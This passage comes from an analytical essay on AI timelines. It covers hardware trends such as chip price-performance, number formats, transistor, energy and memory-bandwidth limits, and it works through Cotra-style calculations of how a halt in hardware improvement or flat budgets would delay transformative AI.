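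The test covers one organisation's work, and a model can fall short of a good employee and still be very useful. The most relevant result for the scaling argument is that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than the other leading model on the real tasks, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A single scale of general capability, whether in benchmark points or in FLOP, leaves out something that matters for doing a job. Some of what is missing may come from training on messier tasks rather than from a larger run, and the anchors can't be used to estimate how much computation that would take.

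## Is AI hardware still improving, and where are the limits?

Computation is still getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, compared with the 32% or so that Cotra had assumed. But Cotra also assumed the gains would continue until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP, and some of the recent progress came from changes that engineers can make only once.

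### Four trends behind one name

People use "Moore's law" for almost any improvement in computing. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made a narrower observation in 1965. He was counting how many transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, a manufacturer could fit on one chip at the lowest price per transistor. The trends that now share the name no longer move together:

| Trend | Measured rate | Doubling time |
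|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Fourfold from Nvidia's V100 (2017) to its H100 (2022) | About 2.5 years |
| Transistors per dollar | Little or no growth since 2011 | – |
| FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | 36% to 62% a year | 1.4 to 2.3 years |
| Performance per dollar | 49% a year, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The evidence is thinnest on transistor costs. Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, the 2023 Asterisk article about how far training could grow, uses estimates from one consultancy, International Business Strategies. In those estimates, the cost per transistor fell until 2011, then rose, and by 2023 was back to about its 2005 level.

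The two estimates of growth in FLOP/s per chip differ mainly because they cover different chips and treat tensor cores differently. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, which is most of the computation a neural network needs. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives 36% a year for a wide range of chips and treats tensor cores as a separate improvement. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, include tensor cores and look only at Nvidia's data-centre chips, the ones most AI companies use. They find a doubling time of 1.43 years, or 62% growth a year.

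Computation can get cheaper even if transistors don't, because each transistor can do more useful arithmetic. The H100 has four times as many transistors as the V100 but performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second.

The 49% figure covers only three years of uneven progress. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026), which is the rate Cotra chose.

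### Gains that engineers can make only once

A chip can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the operations the chip can do per second, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, so AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 is three halvings, which should allow roughly eight times as many operations per second.

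In NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers made training 1.9 times as fast and tripled the peak speed of running a model. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, from 4 to 1. Even if models could train with 1-bit numbers, and each halving doubled the speed, the further gain would be at most fourfold. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room left for such gains.

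Epoch AI estimates that tensor cores and narrower number formats account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since their introduction, measured in orders of magnitude. Machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Without those two changes, it would have grown about 26% a year, doubling every three years.

Specialised circuits may have more room for improvement than number formats. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need only about 4,800. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, guess that at least a third of the chip is devoted to this kind of arithmetic. Even a third would be about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers need. Nobody knows how much of the excess a designer could remove,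 because a chip also needs circuits to control the work and hold data.

Some recent gains have involved trade-offs. Nvidia's GB200 performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, while the later Blackwell Ultra performs only 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The two are equally fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has also given less priority to 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need but AI does not. Designers can make these trade-offs only while chips still have capabilities that AI developers don't use.

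### How small can transistors get?

Chip generation names such as "3 nm" don't measure anything on the chip. In the 3 nm generation, neighbouring gates, the parts of transistors that turn the current on and off, are about 48 nm apart. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap expected this distance to shrink only to 38 nm by 2037. If the other dimension shrank in proportion, the same area would hold just 1.6 times as many transistors.

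One obstacle is that some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off if the gate is very short or the insulation around it is very thin. Smaller transistors also take less energy to switch, and at some point the random motion of atoms can switch them by accident. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this happens in silicon at a gate length of 4 to 5 nm, which she expected the industry to reach by 2030. Other materials might allow shorter gates. A team at Tsinghua University reported a 0.34 nm transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but a factory would have to make tens of billions of them on every chip.

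Engineers have overcome a leakage limit before. In the early 2000s, the industry's forecasters expected leakage to become the largest use of power in a chip by the end of the decade. The industry then adopted the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and controls the current much better than in the older, flat design. With flat transistors, an H100 would leak about 520 watts, most of the 700 it is designed to use. At one published rate for FinFETs, it would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

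Lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, sets another limit. Light cannot easily print features much smaller than half its wavelength, so manufacturers have moved to shorter wavelengths at enormous cost. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines. X-rays have a much shorter wavelength, but they knock loose electrons that blur the pattern. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap, predicted that lithography would reach its limit around 2029.

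The machines can also print only a limited area at a time, and the H100, at 814 square millimetres, is close to the maximum. For Blackwell, Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon in one chip, which doubles the number of transistors but doesn't make each one cheaper.

Manufacturers can also stack circuits vertically, which Constantin thought could increase transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. But stacking makes heat harder to remove. Memory is especially sensitive to heat because it loses stored data faster when warm. The chip must then refresh the data more often, which produces more heat.

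Epoch AI tried to forecast when smaller transistors would stop making chips faster. It fitted a model to 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the progress. The model predicted that gains would end between about 2027 and 2035, with chips reaching 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

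AMD's MI300X entered that range in 2023, at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By 2025, however, Blackwell Ultra reached 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic using tensor cores. The forecast may still be right about shrinking transistors, but it left out the improvements that have mattered most for AI.

### How little energy can an operation use?

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient chips could become if engineers kept improving CMOS, the standard technology for making them. In their model, each operation uses energy in two ways:

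energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

The first term is the energy needed to switch transistors on and off. Landauer's principle sets the minimum at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased, but a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times as much. The second term is the energy needed to charge the tiny wires that connect the transistors.

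At the middle of each range they considered, a 4-bit operation needs about 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Charging 300 wires, each about 49 nm long, to a quarter of a volt takes about the same energy. Together they use roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which allows about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Their full calculation samples the ranges many times and gives a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a high value for either the switching or the wiring energy is enough to make the total high.

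The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading chips has risen 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 allowing for a factor of five either way. Progress may already be slower. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of about 32% a year. That rate would move the central date to the early 2040s.

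Energy also limits how cheap computation can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if equally efficient chips were free, computation would be only 11 times cheaper. At the limit of energy efficiency, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 10²² operations at 16 bits, or 1.7 × 10²³ at 4 bits.

Cotra's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is about 100 times too high for 16-bit arithmetic on CMOS chips and six times too high for 4-bit arithmetic, even if the hardware is free. Reaching it would probably require much cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer. Ho and colleagues left out several candidates, including optical computers and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy they use for switching. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but their light channels must be hundreds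 of nanometres wide, so they take up far more space than transistors.

### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

A chip can do arithmetic only on data that has reached it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write per second, doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At the rates they measured, 16-bit arithmetic would become about 127 times faster over ten years, but bandwidth only about eight times faster.

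An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reads roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it must do about 300 operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A model generating text for one user does only about one operation per byte, because it reads each two-byte parameter from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic circuits then sit idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users at once reduces the idle time because the chip can use each parameter for all of them before reading the next. Training has less idle time for the same reason, since it uses each parameter on many pieces of text.

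High-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of memory close to the processor, has helped bandwidth grow, but in 2023 the most advanced kind cost about 40 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The delay before data starts to arrive is also a problem, and according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, it has not improved between generations.

Better software can reduce how often a chip has to access memory. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, tripled the training speed of GPT-2. Constantin warned that this result was unusually good, since that calculation accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of most training runs.

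### The Transistor Cliff, three years on

Constantin described three scenarios for AI hardware through 2040. In a pessimistic one, peak FLOP/s per chip would rise about 100-fold by 2030 and then stop. If manufacturers could keep increasing density by stacking transistors, it might rise about 100,000-fold by 2040. But if memory was the bottleneck, usable training computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that last scenario, she wrote, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

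Chips have improved more slowly than the first two cases require. From the H100 in 2022 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025, 16-bit performance rose 2.5-fold. Steady progress toward a hundredfold gain by 2030 would have required a 5.6-fold rise in those three years. Switching to 4-bit arithmetic could bring the gain to about tenfold, but developers can make that switch only once. A gain of five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2040 would require doubling every 13 months, which is faster than the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, even with tensor cores included.

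Constantin's memory case failed in the other direction, by allowing too little growth. It allowed training computation to grow threefold by 2030, but by 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had used about ten times as much as the largest run of 2023. OpenAI also released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 a year later, but the names alone are weak evidence of growth, since GPT-5 was a smaller step up in training computation than earlier models.

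Her calculation went wrong because it assumed that one memory system had to supply all the data for a training run. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, or about 19% a year. If that continued from 2023, it would grow about threefold by 2030 and 18-fold by 2040, almost exactly the limits she gave for training. But each chip comes with its own memory, so a company that buys more chips also gets more total bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, even though bandwidth per chip has grown much more slowly.

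Buying more chips can't make up for the limits of individual chips indefinitely. The chips have to exchange results, which takes time, and a model must finish learning from one batch of data before it starts on the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, increasing them further helps little. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would not cap a training run on modern hardware until at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 1,500 times the largest run of 2026.

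### Have the gains already run out?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware improvements have nearly run out. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, he argues that graphics chips' performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on one-off features such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips into racks and data centres to run out by about 2026 or 2027, leaving one or two more years of useful scaling.

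Dettmers developed widely used methods for running and fine-tuning models at low precision. He argues more broadly that moving data has become the main constraint on computing. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient, but a larger memory takes up more space, so data has to travel further and takes longer to arrive. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that can do far more arithmetic, but the memory could not supply data fast enough.

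The price data contradict his claim about 2018. Epoch AI's measure of performance multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision scores the same. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 of 2020. That is a doubling about every 2.7 years, close to the long-run trend. Both chips have tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, so adding those features cannot explain the gain.

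However, this measures peak arithmetic, which Dettmers thinks is increasingly useless. Epoch AI's inference index is a better test because it also counts memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew nearly twice as much in a year as its capacity for arithmetic, which suggests that newer systems are also better balanced.

Improvement continued into 2026. From the second quarter to the third, Broadcom, which manufactures Google's TPU chips, increased the number it shipped by about 65%, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the faster growth in computing power to a shift to more powerful chips. The average chip shipped was about 20% more powerful than three months earlier. A new model entering production can cause a jump like this, so it doesn't establish a trend, but it doesn't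 look like the end of progress either.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers leave most of their existing hardware's capacity unused. According to Together AI's summary of his argument, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and running a model often uses less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest hardware.

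If developers raised utilisation from 20% to 60%, about the best anyone had achieved on the A100, they could do three times as much training with the same chips. But this, too, is a one-time gain. Low utilisation may also partly result from the problem Dettmers describes, since chips can't do arithmetic at full speed while they wait for data. Dettmers and Fu debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed how moving data limits performance and Fu stressed how much performance better software could recover.

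Dettmers's argument is more persuasive as a forecast for the 2030s than as a description of the 2020s. Number formats have almost no room left to shrink, and new generations of transistors are arriving more slowly, as the computer scientist John Hennessy also notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). If nothing replaces the one-off gains, hardware improvement will probably slow from the recent 49% a year to closer to 20–30%, well before chips reach the energy limit.

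### Memory prices in 2026

High-bandwidth memory became sharply more expensive in early 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. AI chips had used more than 90% of the world's production the year before. In December 2025, an executive at Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, called the gap between supply and demand the worst in their 25 years in the industry. Prices had also risen for phones, cars and game consoles, which use memory from the same manufacturers.

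Evidence on chip prices is older, because Epoch AI's price comparison ends in December 2025. By then, the price of an H100 had fallen from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000. Newer chips cost more but were better value. Sellers have large margins, so a rise in memory prices need not raise chip prices in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that components for AI chips cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, while its sales data imply that buyers spent about $196 billion. The second figure includes a few more manufacturers, but that is far from enough to explain the gap.

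By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is that Google designs its own chips and pays only the cost of having them made, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. More competition could therefore make computation cheaper even if chips stopped improving, but only until profit margins became thin.

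The rise in memory prices looks like the result of a shortage, not a technical limit, because chips kept improving. At a technical limit, new chips would offer no more bandwidth or arithmetic than old ones at any price. The computing power sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year in late 2026, but manufacturers could not expand fast enough to meet demand. This was partly because a chip needs processors, memory and packaging, and production can grow only as fast as the scarcest of them.

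A shortage can still hold AI back. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that scarce computing power would make the best models more expensive to use and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. A developer with a fixed budget can also afford less training while prices are high, whatever the cause. But unlike a physical limit, a shortage can end, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

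## How long would a halt in hardware improvement delay transformative AI?

In a hardware halt, the amount of computation a dollar buys stops rising. AI companies could still buy more chips, so training runs would keep growing, but only as fast as budgets did. A compute slowdown is broader and covers any slowing of growth in the total computation used to develop AI, whether from a shortage of money, factories, electricity or something else. A hardware halt on its own might delay TAI by less than a year. Combined with flat budgets and slow progress in algorithms, it could delay TAI by decades.

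### Cotra's model without better chips

In an essay on Cotra's report, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford even a rerun of evolution. He tried different limits on how far price-performance could improve and gave the chance that training TAI becomes affordable by 2100:

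| Total improvement in price-performance | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 900-fold | 52% |
| About 90,000-fold | 66% |
| About 9-million-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 78% |

Without any hardware gains, the median date moves from 2052 to some time after 2100, a delay of more than 48 years. The model is less sensitive to hardware gains than this delay suggests, because the top and bottom rows of the table differ by seven orders of magnitude in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about six percentage points to the probability of transformative AI, which is expected because the forecast spreads the training requirement over some twenty orders of magnitude.

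A hand calculation gives a similar result. One percent of US output in 2100 would be about $2 trillion, which would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the 2020 price. That is far more than the lifetime anchor requires after a century of better algorithms, slightly less than the short-horizon median and about a 150th of the medium-horizon median. The 34% also depends on growing budgets, although Nostalgebraist attributed it to algorithmic progress alone. A budget that stayed at $1 billion would buy only 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly the final median for the lifetime anchor, and that anchor has just 5% of the weight.

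Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that he never entirely understood nostalgebraist's objection. He argues that Cotra's forecast also assumes no meteor hits the Earth first, and that a model can be useful if a reader accepts its background assumptions. He adds that AGI seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption that it would continue ended up not mattering much. He was more sympathetic in a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, where he wrote that a forecast may reasonably depend on one important number, but that a model with many parameters can give the impression that it depends on much more.

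The comparison with a meteor is weak because a large strike this century is very unlikely, whereas in 2020 there were good reasons to expect chips to improve more slowly. Cotra's median also relied on the price of computing falling a thousandfold between 2025 and 2050. Alexander's point about dates is better, because if AGI arrives around 2030, developers will have needed the price to fall only about fivefold after 2025.

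Cotra's published probabilities don't account for a possible halt, because the model uses a single guess for the path of prices. Barnett made a general version of this criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Based on Nostalgebraist's figures, a forecaster who thought there was a one-in-five chance that prices would never fall again, and otherwise agreed with Cotra, would put the chance of affordable TAI by 2100 at about 69% instead of 78%.

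### Calculating the delay

Since growth rates in orders of magnitude add up, the time needed to close a gap is:

years = gap / (s + h + a)

Here s, h and a are the growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. A halt sets h to zero, so the delay is the difference between two such times:

delay = gap / (s + a) − gap / (s + h + a)

This example uses a gap of five orders of magnitude, slightly more than the 4.3 between the estimated largest training run of 2026 and Cotra's medium-horizon requirement. It ignores any limits on the three trends and assumes that algorithms improve as fast after the halt as before it.

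At Cotra's 2020 rates, hardware adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.10. If spending is flat, closing a gap of 5 orders of magnitude takes 5 / 0.22, or about 23 years. Without hardware gains it takes 5 / 0.10, or 50 years, so the halt delays transformative AI by about 27 years.

The rates of about 2025 are much faster. Spending grew about 2.5-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which makes 0.40, 0.15 and 0.48 orders of magnitude. The gap then closes in 4.9 years with better chips and 5.7 years without them. The table also shows what happens when the gap is ten orders of magnitude:

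| Rates | Gap of 5: chips improve | Gap of 5: halt | Gap of 10: chips improve | Gap of 10: halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rates, flat spending | 23 years | 50 years | 45 years | 100 years |
| 2020 rates, spending doubles every 2 years | 13.5 years | 20 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| 2025 rates, flat spending | 8.0 years | 10.5 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 2025 rates, spending grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.9 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years | 11.4 years |

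Doubling the gap doubles the delay, but the other growth rates matter more. For the same gap of five, the halt delays transformative AI by about ten months in the bottom row and 27 years in the top row, although hardware was improving at almost the same rate in both. The delays differ because hardware contributed 14% of total growth in the bottom row and 55% in the top row.

### When does the delay last decades?

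Suppose hardware had been improving by 40% a year and then stopped. The delay would reach 20 years only if spending and algorithms together grew by less than about 35% a year for a gap of five orders of magnitude, or about 60% for a gap of ten. Algorithms alone were improving by about 200% a year in 2025, so a delay of decades would require algorithmic progress to slow sharply and budgets to stop growing. With flat spending, Cotra's 2020 rates are low enough to produce a delay of at least 20 years for both gaps.

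If TAI is only two orders of magnitude away, a long delay would be even harder to produce, because the combined gains from spending and algorithms would have to stay below about 17% a year.

The delay also depends on when the halt begins. If the bottom row's rates held for three years before chips stopped improving, progress would already have covered most of the five orders of magnitude, and the delay would shrink from ten months to about four. In the top row, a halt that began after ten years would still delay transformative AI by 15 years.

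Chip improvement is also more likely to slow than to stop altogether. If growth in price-performance fell from 40% to 20% a year, with flat spending and algorithmic progress at its 2025 rate, a compute gap of five orders of magnitude would take 9 years to close instead of 8. A complete halt would add two and a half years to the original 8.

Fixed rates leave out the feedback in Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up research. In its central scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, progress becomes extremely fast from about 2040, mostly in software but with a big boost to hardware. In the 2025 update of the model, algorithms improve by six to seven orders of magnitude and hardware by about four during the two years around full automation. A halt would remove the hardware gain, but much of that gain comes when AI can already do nearly all economic tasks, so losing it would slow later progress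 more than it would delay TAI.

### How long can money make up for better chips?

While budgets are growing, a developer can respond to a halt by spending more. To get as much computation as improving chips would have given it, the developer would have to spend 1.4 times as much after one year and 5.4 times as much after five. Its spending would have to grow 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If the developer can afford this, the halt causes no delay, but the developer reaches its budget limit sooner.

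Cotra limits spending on a training run to 1% of US output, which would be about $240 billion in 2026 under her growth assumption. That is 120 times the cost of the largest run that year, which was about $2 billion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer would reach the limit in early 2032. If the price of compute stopped falling at the end of 2026 and the developer spent enough extra to compensate, it would reach the limit in late 2030. After that, further gains would have to come from algorithms or economic growth.

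The practical limit may come earlier, because the data centre behind a training run costs far more than the run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $6 billion on computing in mid-2024 and roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, including experiments and serving customers as well as training.

Investors could in theory pay for several more orders of magnitude of compute immediately. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. If the resulting models earned less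 than investors hoped, most of that money would be wasted.

Epoch AI therefore expects investors to proceed in stages. They might pay for ten times as much computing power, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next tenfold increase. This is cheaper than expanding a thousandfold and then finding too little demand, but it makes the growth of computing power depend on how long each stage takes.

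### Bigger projects take longer to build

The time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model is its lead time. It was close to zero when developers could rent all the chips they needed, because cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds of chips at a few days' notice. At larger scales, developers have to wait for something to be built. Epoch AI estimated the lead times:

| A developer's investment in computing | What takes the time | Lead time |
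|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

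The last row reflects the limits of existing factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024. A $300 billion investment might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, and permits can take several more.

On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI owned or used more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that to about 2035.

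The five-year delay is longer than a simple calculation would give. $15 billion and $1 trillion are only 1.8 factors of ten apart, so adding one year for each factor would move the date to about 2032. Epoch AI instead lets the delays accumulate as projects grow. That makes sense if investors wait for the results of one stage before starting the next, but a company that orders land, power and chips in advance would avoid some of the waiting. Elsewhere, the same article implies a delay of eight months per tenfold increase and says the true figure could be four months. It is more certain that there would be a delay than that it would last five years.

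Some projects have been much faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that size would normally take one to two years. Governments could also shorten lead times with an effort like the Manhattan Project, and investors might commit earlier if tests better predicted what a model would earn. But Meta expected its Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years.

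The slowdown had not clearly arrived by late 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate was for a developer's total stock of computing, not its largest training run. Epoch AI expected training computation to keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to training. That share can't exceed 100%, so growth in training computation must eventually slow too.

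If a trillion-dollar cluster arrives in 2035, OpenAI's investment will have grown about 1.5-fold a year on average. If spending grows at that rate, and hardware and algorithms improve at 2025 rates, a gap of five orders of magnitude would take 6.2 years to close. A hardware halt would raise this to 7.6 years. The halt would also lengthen projects. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, a developer needs to spend only about 3.6 times as much, in today's dollars, to buy ten times as much computation three years from now. Without improvement, it needs ten times as many chips and the electricity to run them. Colossus uses about 300 megawatts, so a cluster with ten times its power demand would need about 3 gigawatts.

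### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI scaling, thinks funding can't keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, training computation would grow mainly because computing became cheaper, and would take until about 2050 to repeat the growth of the 2020s.

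If training computation grows 3.5-fold a year, it increases about 1,800-fold from 2022 to 2028. With flat budgets and price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, another 1,800-fold increase would take 22 years, and it would never happen if chips also stopped improving.

Nesov does not particularly expect this future. It requires reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to fail at scale, and no other transformative advance to arrive before 2045. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the first condition, since they come from the kind of task where such training should work best. AI's future revenue is harder to judge. AI could earn enough to justify $100 billion data centres but not trillion-dollar ones, and it would be a commercial success by ordinary standards at either level.

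Nesov also assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper after budgets stop growing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, questioned this in an online exchange. Keeping up the rate of hardware improvement has probably required ever more spending on chip research, much of it funded by chip sales. If sales stopped growing, companies such as Nvidia would probably stop raising their research budgets, and Todd thought hardware gains might fall to nearly zero. A plateau in spending on computing could therefore cause a halt in hardware improvement.

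Nesov replied that chip research takes many years to yield results, so the heavy investment of 2022 to 2030 might still be improving hardware well into the 2030s. He also doubted that spending would level off completely, since wider use of AI would keep it growing for many years. Todd acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might fund research into smaller transistors. Neither had strong evidence, but Todd's argument is a good reason not to treat the two slowdowns as independent.

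If spending growth and hardware improvement stop together, the fairest comparison is with 2025's trends continuing. A gap of five orders of magnitude would then take 10.5 years to close instead of 4.9, a delay of over five years. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the delay would be about 11 years. Most of the delay comes from flat spending, and the rest from the halt in hardware improvement.

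Falling profit margins could partly offset the halt. Another participant in the exchange expected Nvidia's chips to become up to four times cheaper as its margin shrank. Nesov pointed out that the chips are only part of a data centre's cost. Nvidia receives about $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion spent on each gigawatt of capacity. Cutting that $22 billion by three quarters would reduce the total to $33.5 billion, making computation about 1.5 times cheaper. This one-time saving is equivalent to a little over a year of progress at the usual rate. Power equipment, buildings and networks might also become cheaper after chips stopped improving.

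### Early 2030s or much later?

These limits have led some people to think that TAI will arrive by the early 2030s or not for a long time afterwards. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, so each year shows whether another order of magnitude is enough for TAI. Once spending levels off, compute will grow more slowly, and if TAI needs more than is available by then, it could remain out of reach for decades.

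Nostalgebraist's table gives a rough estimate of how sharp the change would be. If each order of magnitude adds six percentage points to the chance that TAI is affordable, growth at 2025 rates adds about six points a year. With flat budgets the figure falls to just under four, and a hardware halt lowers it to just under three, so progress would be about half as fast. The probability nearly stops rising, at about 0.6 points a year, only if algorithmic progress also slows to Cotra's 2020 rate.

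The same calculation gives dates for individual anchors. Suppose that 2025's rates hold until the end of 2028, as in the earlier version of Nesov's slowdown, and then budgets stop growing. The estimated largest run of 2026 was 4.3 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon requirement in effective compute, and 7.8 short of the long-horizon one. Ignoring limits on algorithms, developers would reach the two medians in these years:

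| After 2028 | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 2031 | 2034 |
| Budgets flat | 2032 | 2038 |
| Budgets flat, hardware halt | 2033 | 2041 |
| Budgets flat, algorithms at 2020 rate | 2038 | 2052 |
| Budgets flat, algorithms at 2020 rate, hardware halt | 2051 | 2086 |

The short-horizon requirement is less than one order of magnitude away, so developers would pass it before the slowdown began.

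With fast algorithmic progress, the dates run from 2031 to 2041 without an obvious gap, so the claim that TAI comes either early or much later is only partly right. A hardware halt delays these dates by one to three years. With slow algorithmic progress, a halt delays TAI by about 13 years for the medium horizon and 34 for the long one. The dates also depend heavily on when budgets stop growing. If budgets keep growing until the end of 2030, developers reach the medium-horizon median between 2031 and 2033 in every row, even when algorithms slow down and chips stop improving.

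## Would algorithms keep improving if computing power stopped growing?

The delays calculated so far assume that algorithms improve as fast after a halt as before it. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. If the supply of computation stopped growing, a company could no longer keep increasing the number of ideas it tests each year or the size of the models it tests them on.

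But AI systems already do part of the work of AI researchers, and better algorithms let a company run more of these systems on the same chips. If this effect is strong enough, algorithms could improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. How long a halt in hardware growth delays transformative AI depends heavily on which effect is stronger.

### Gains that appear only at scale

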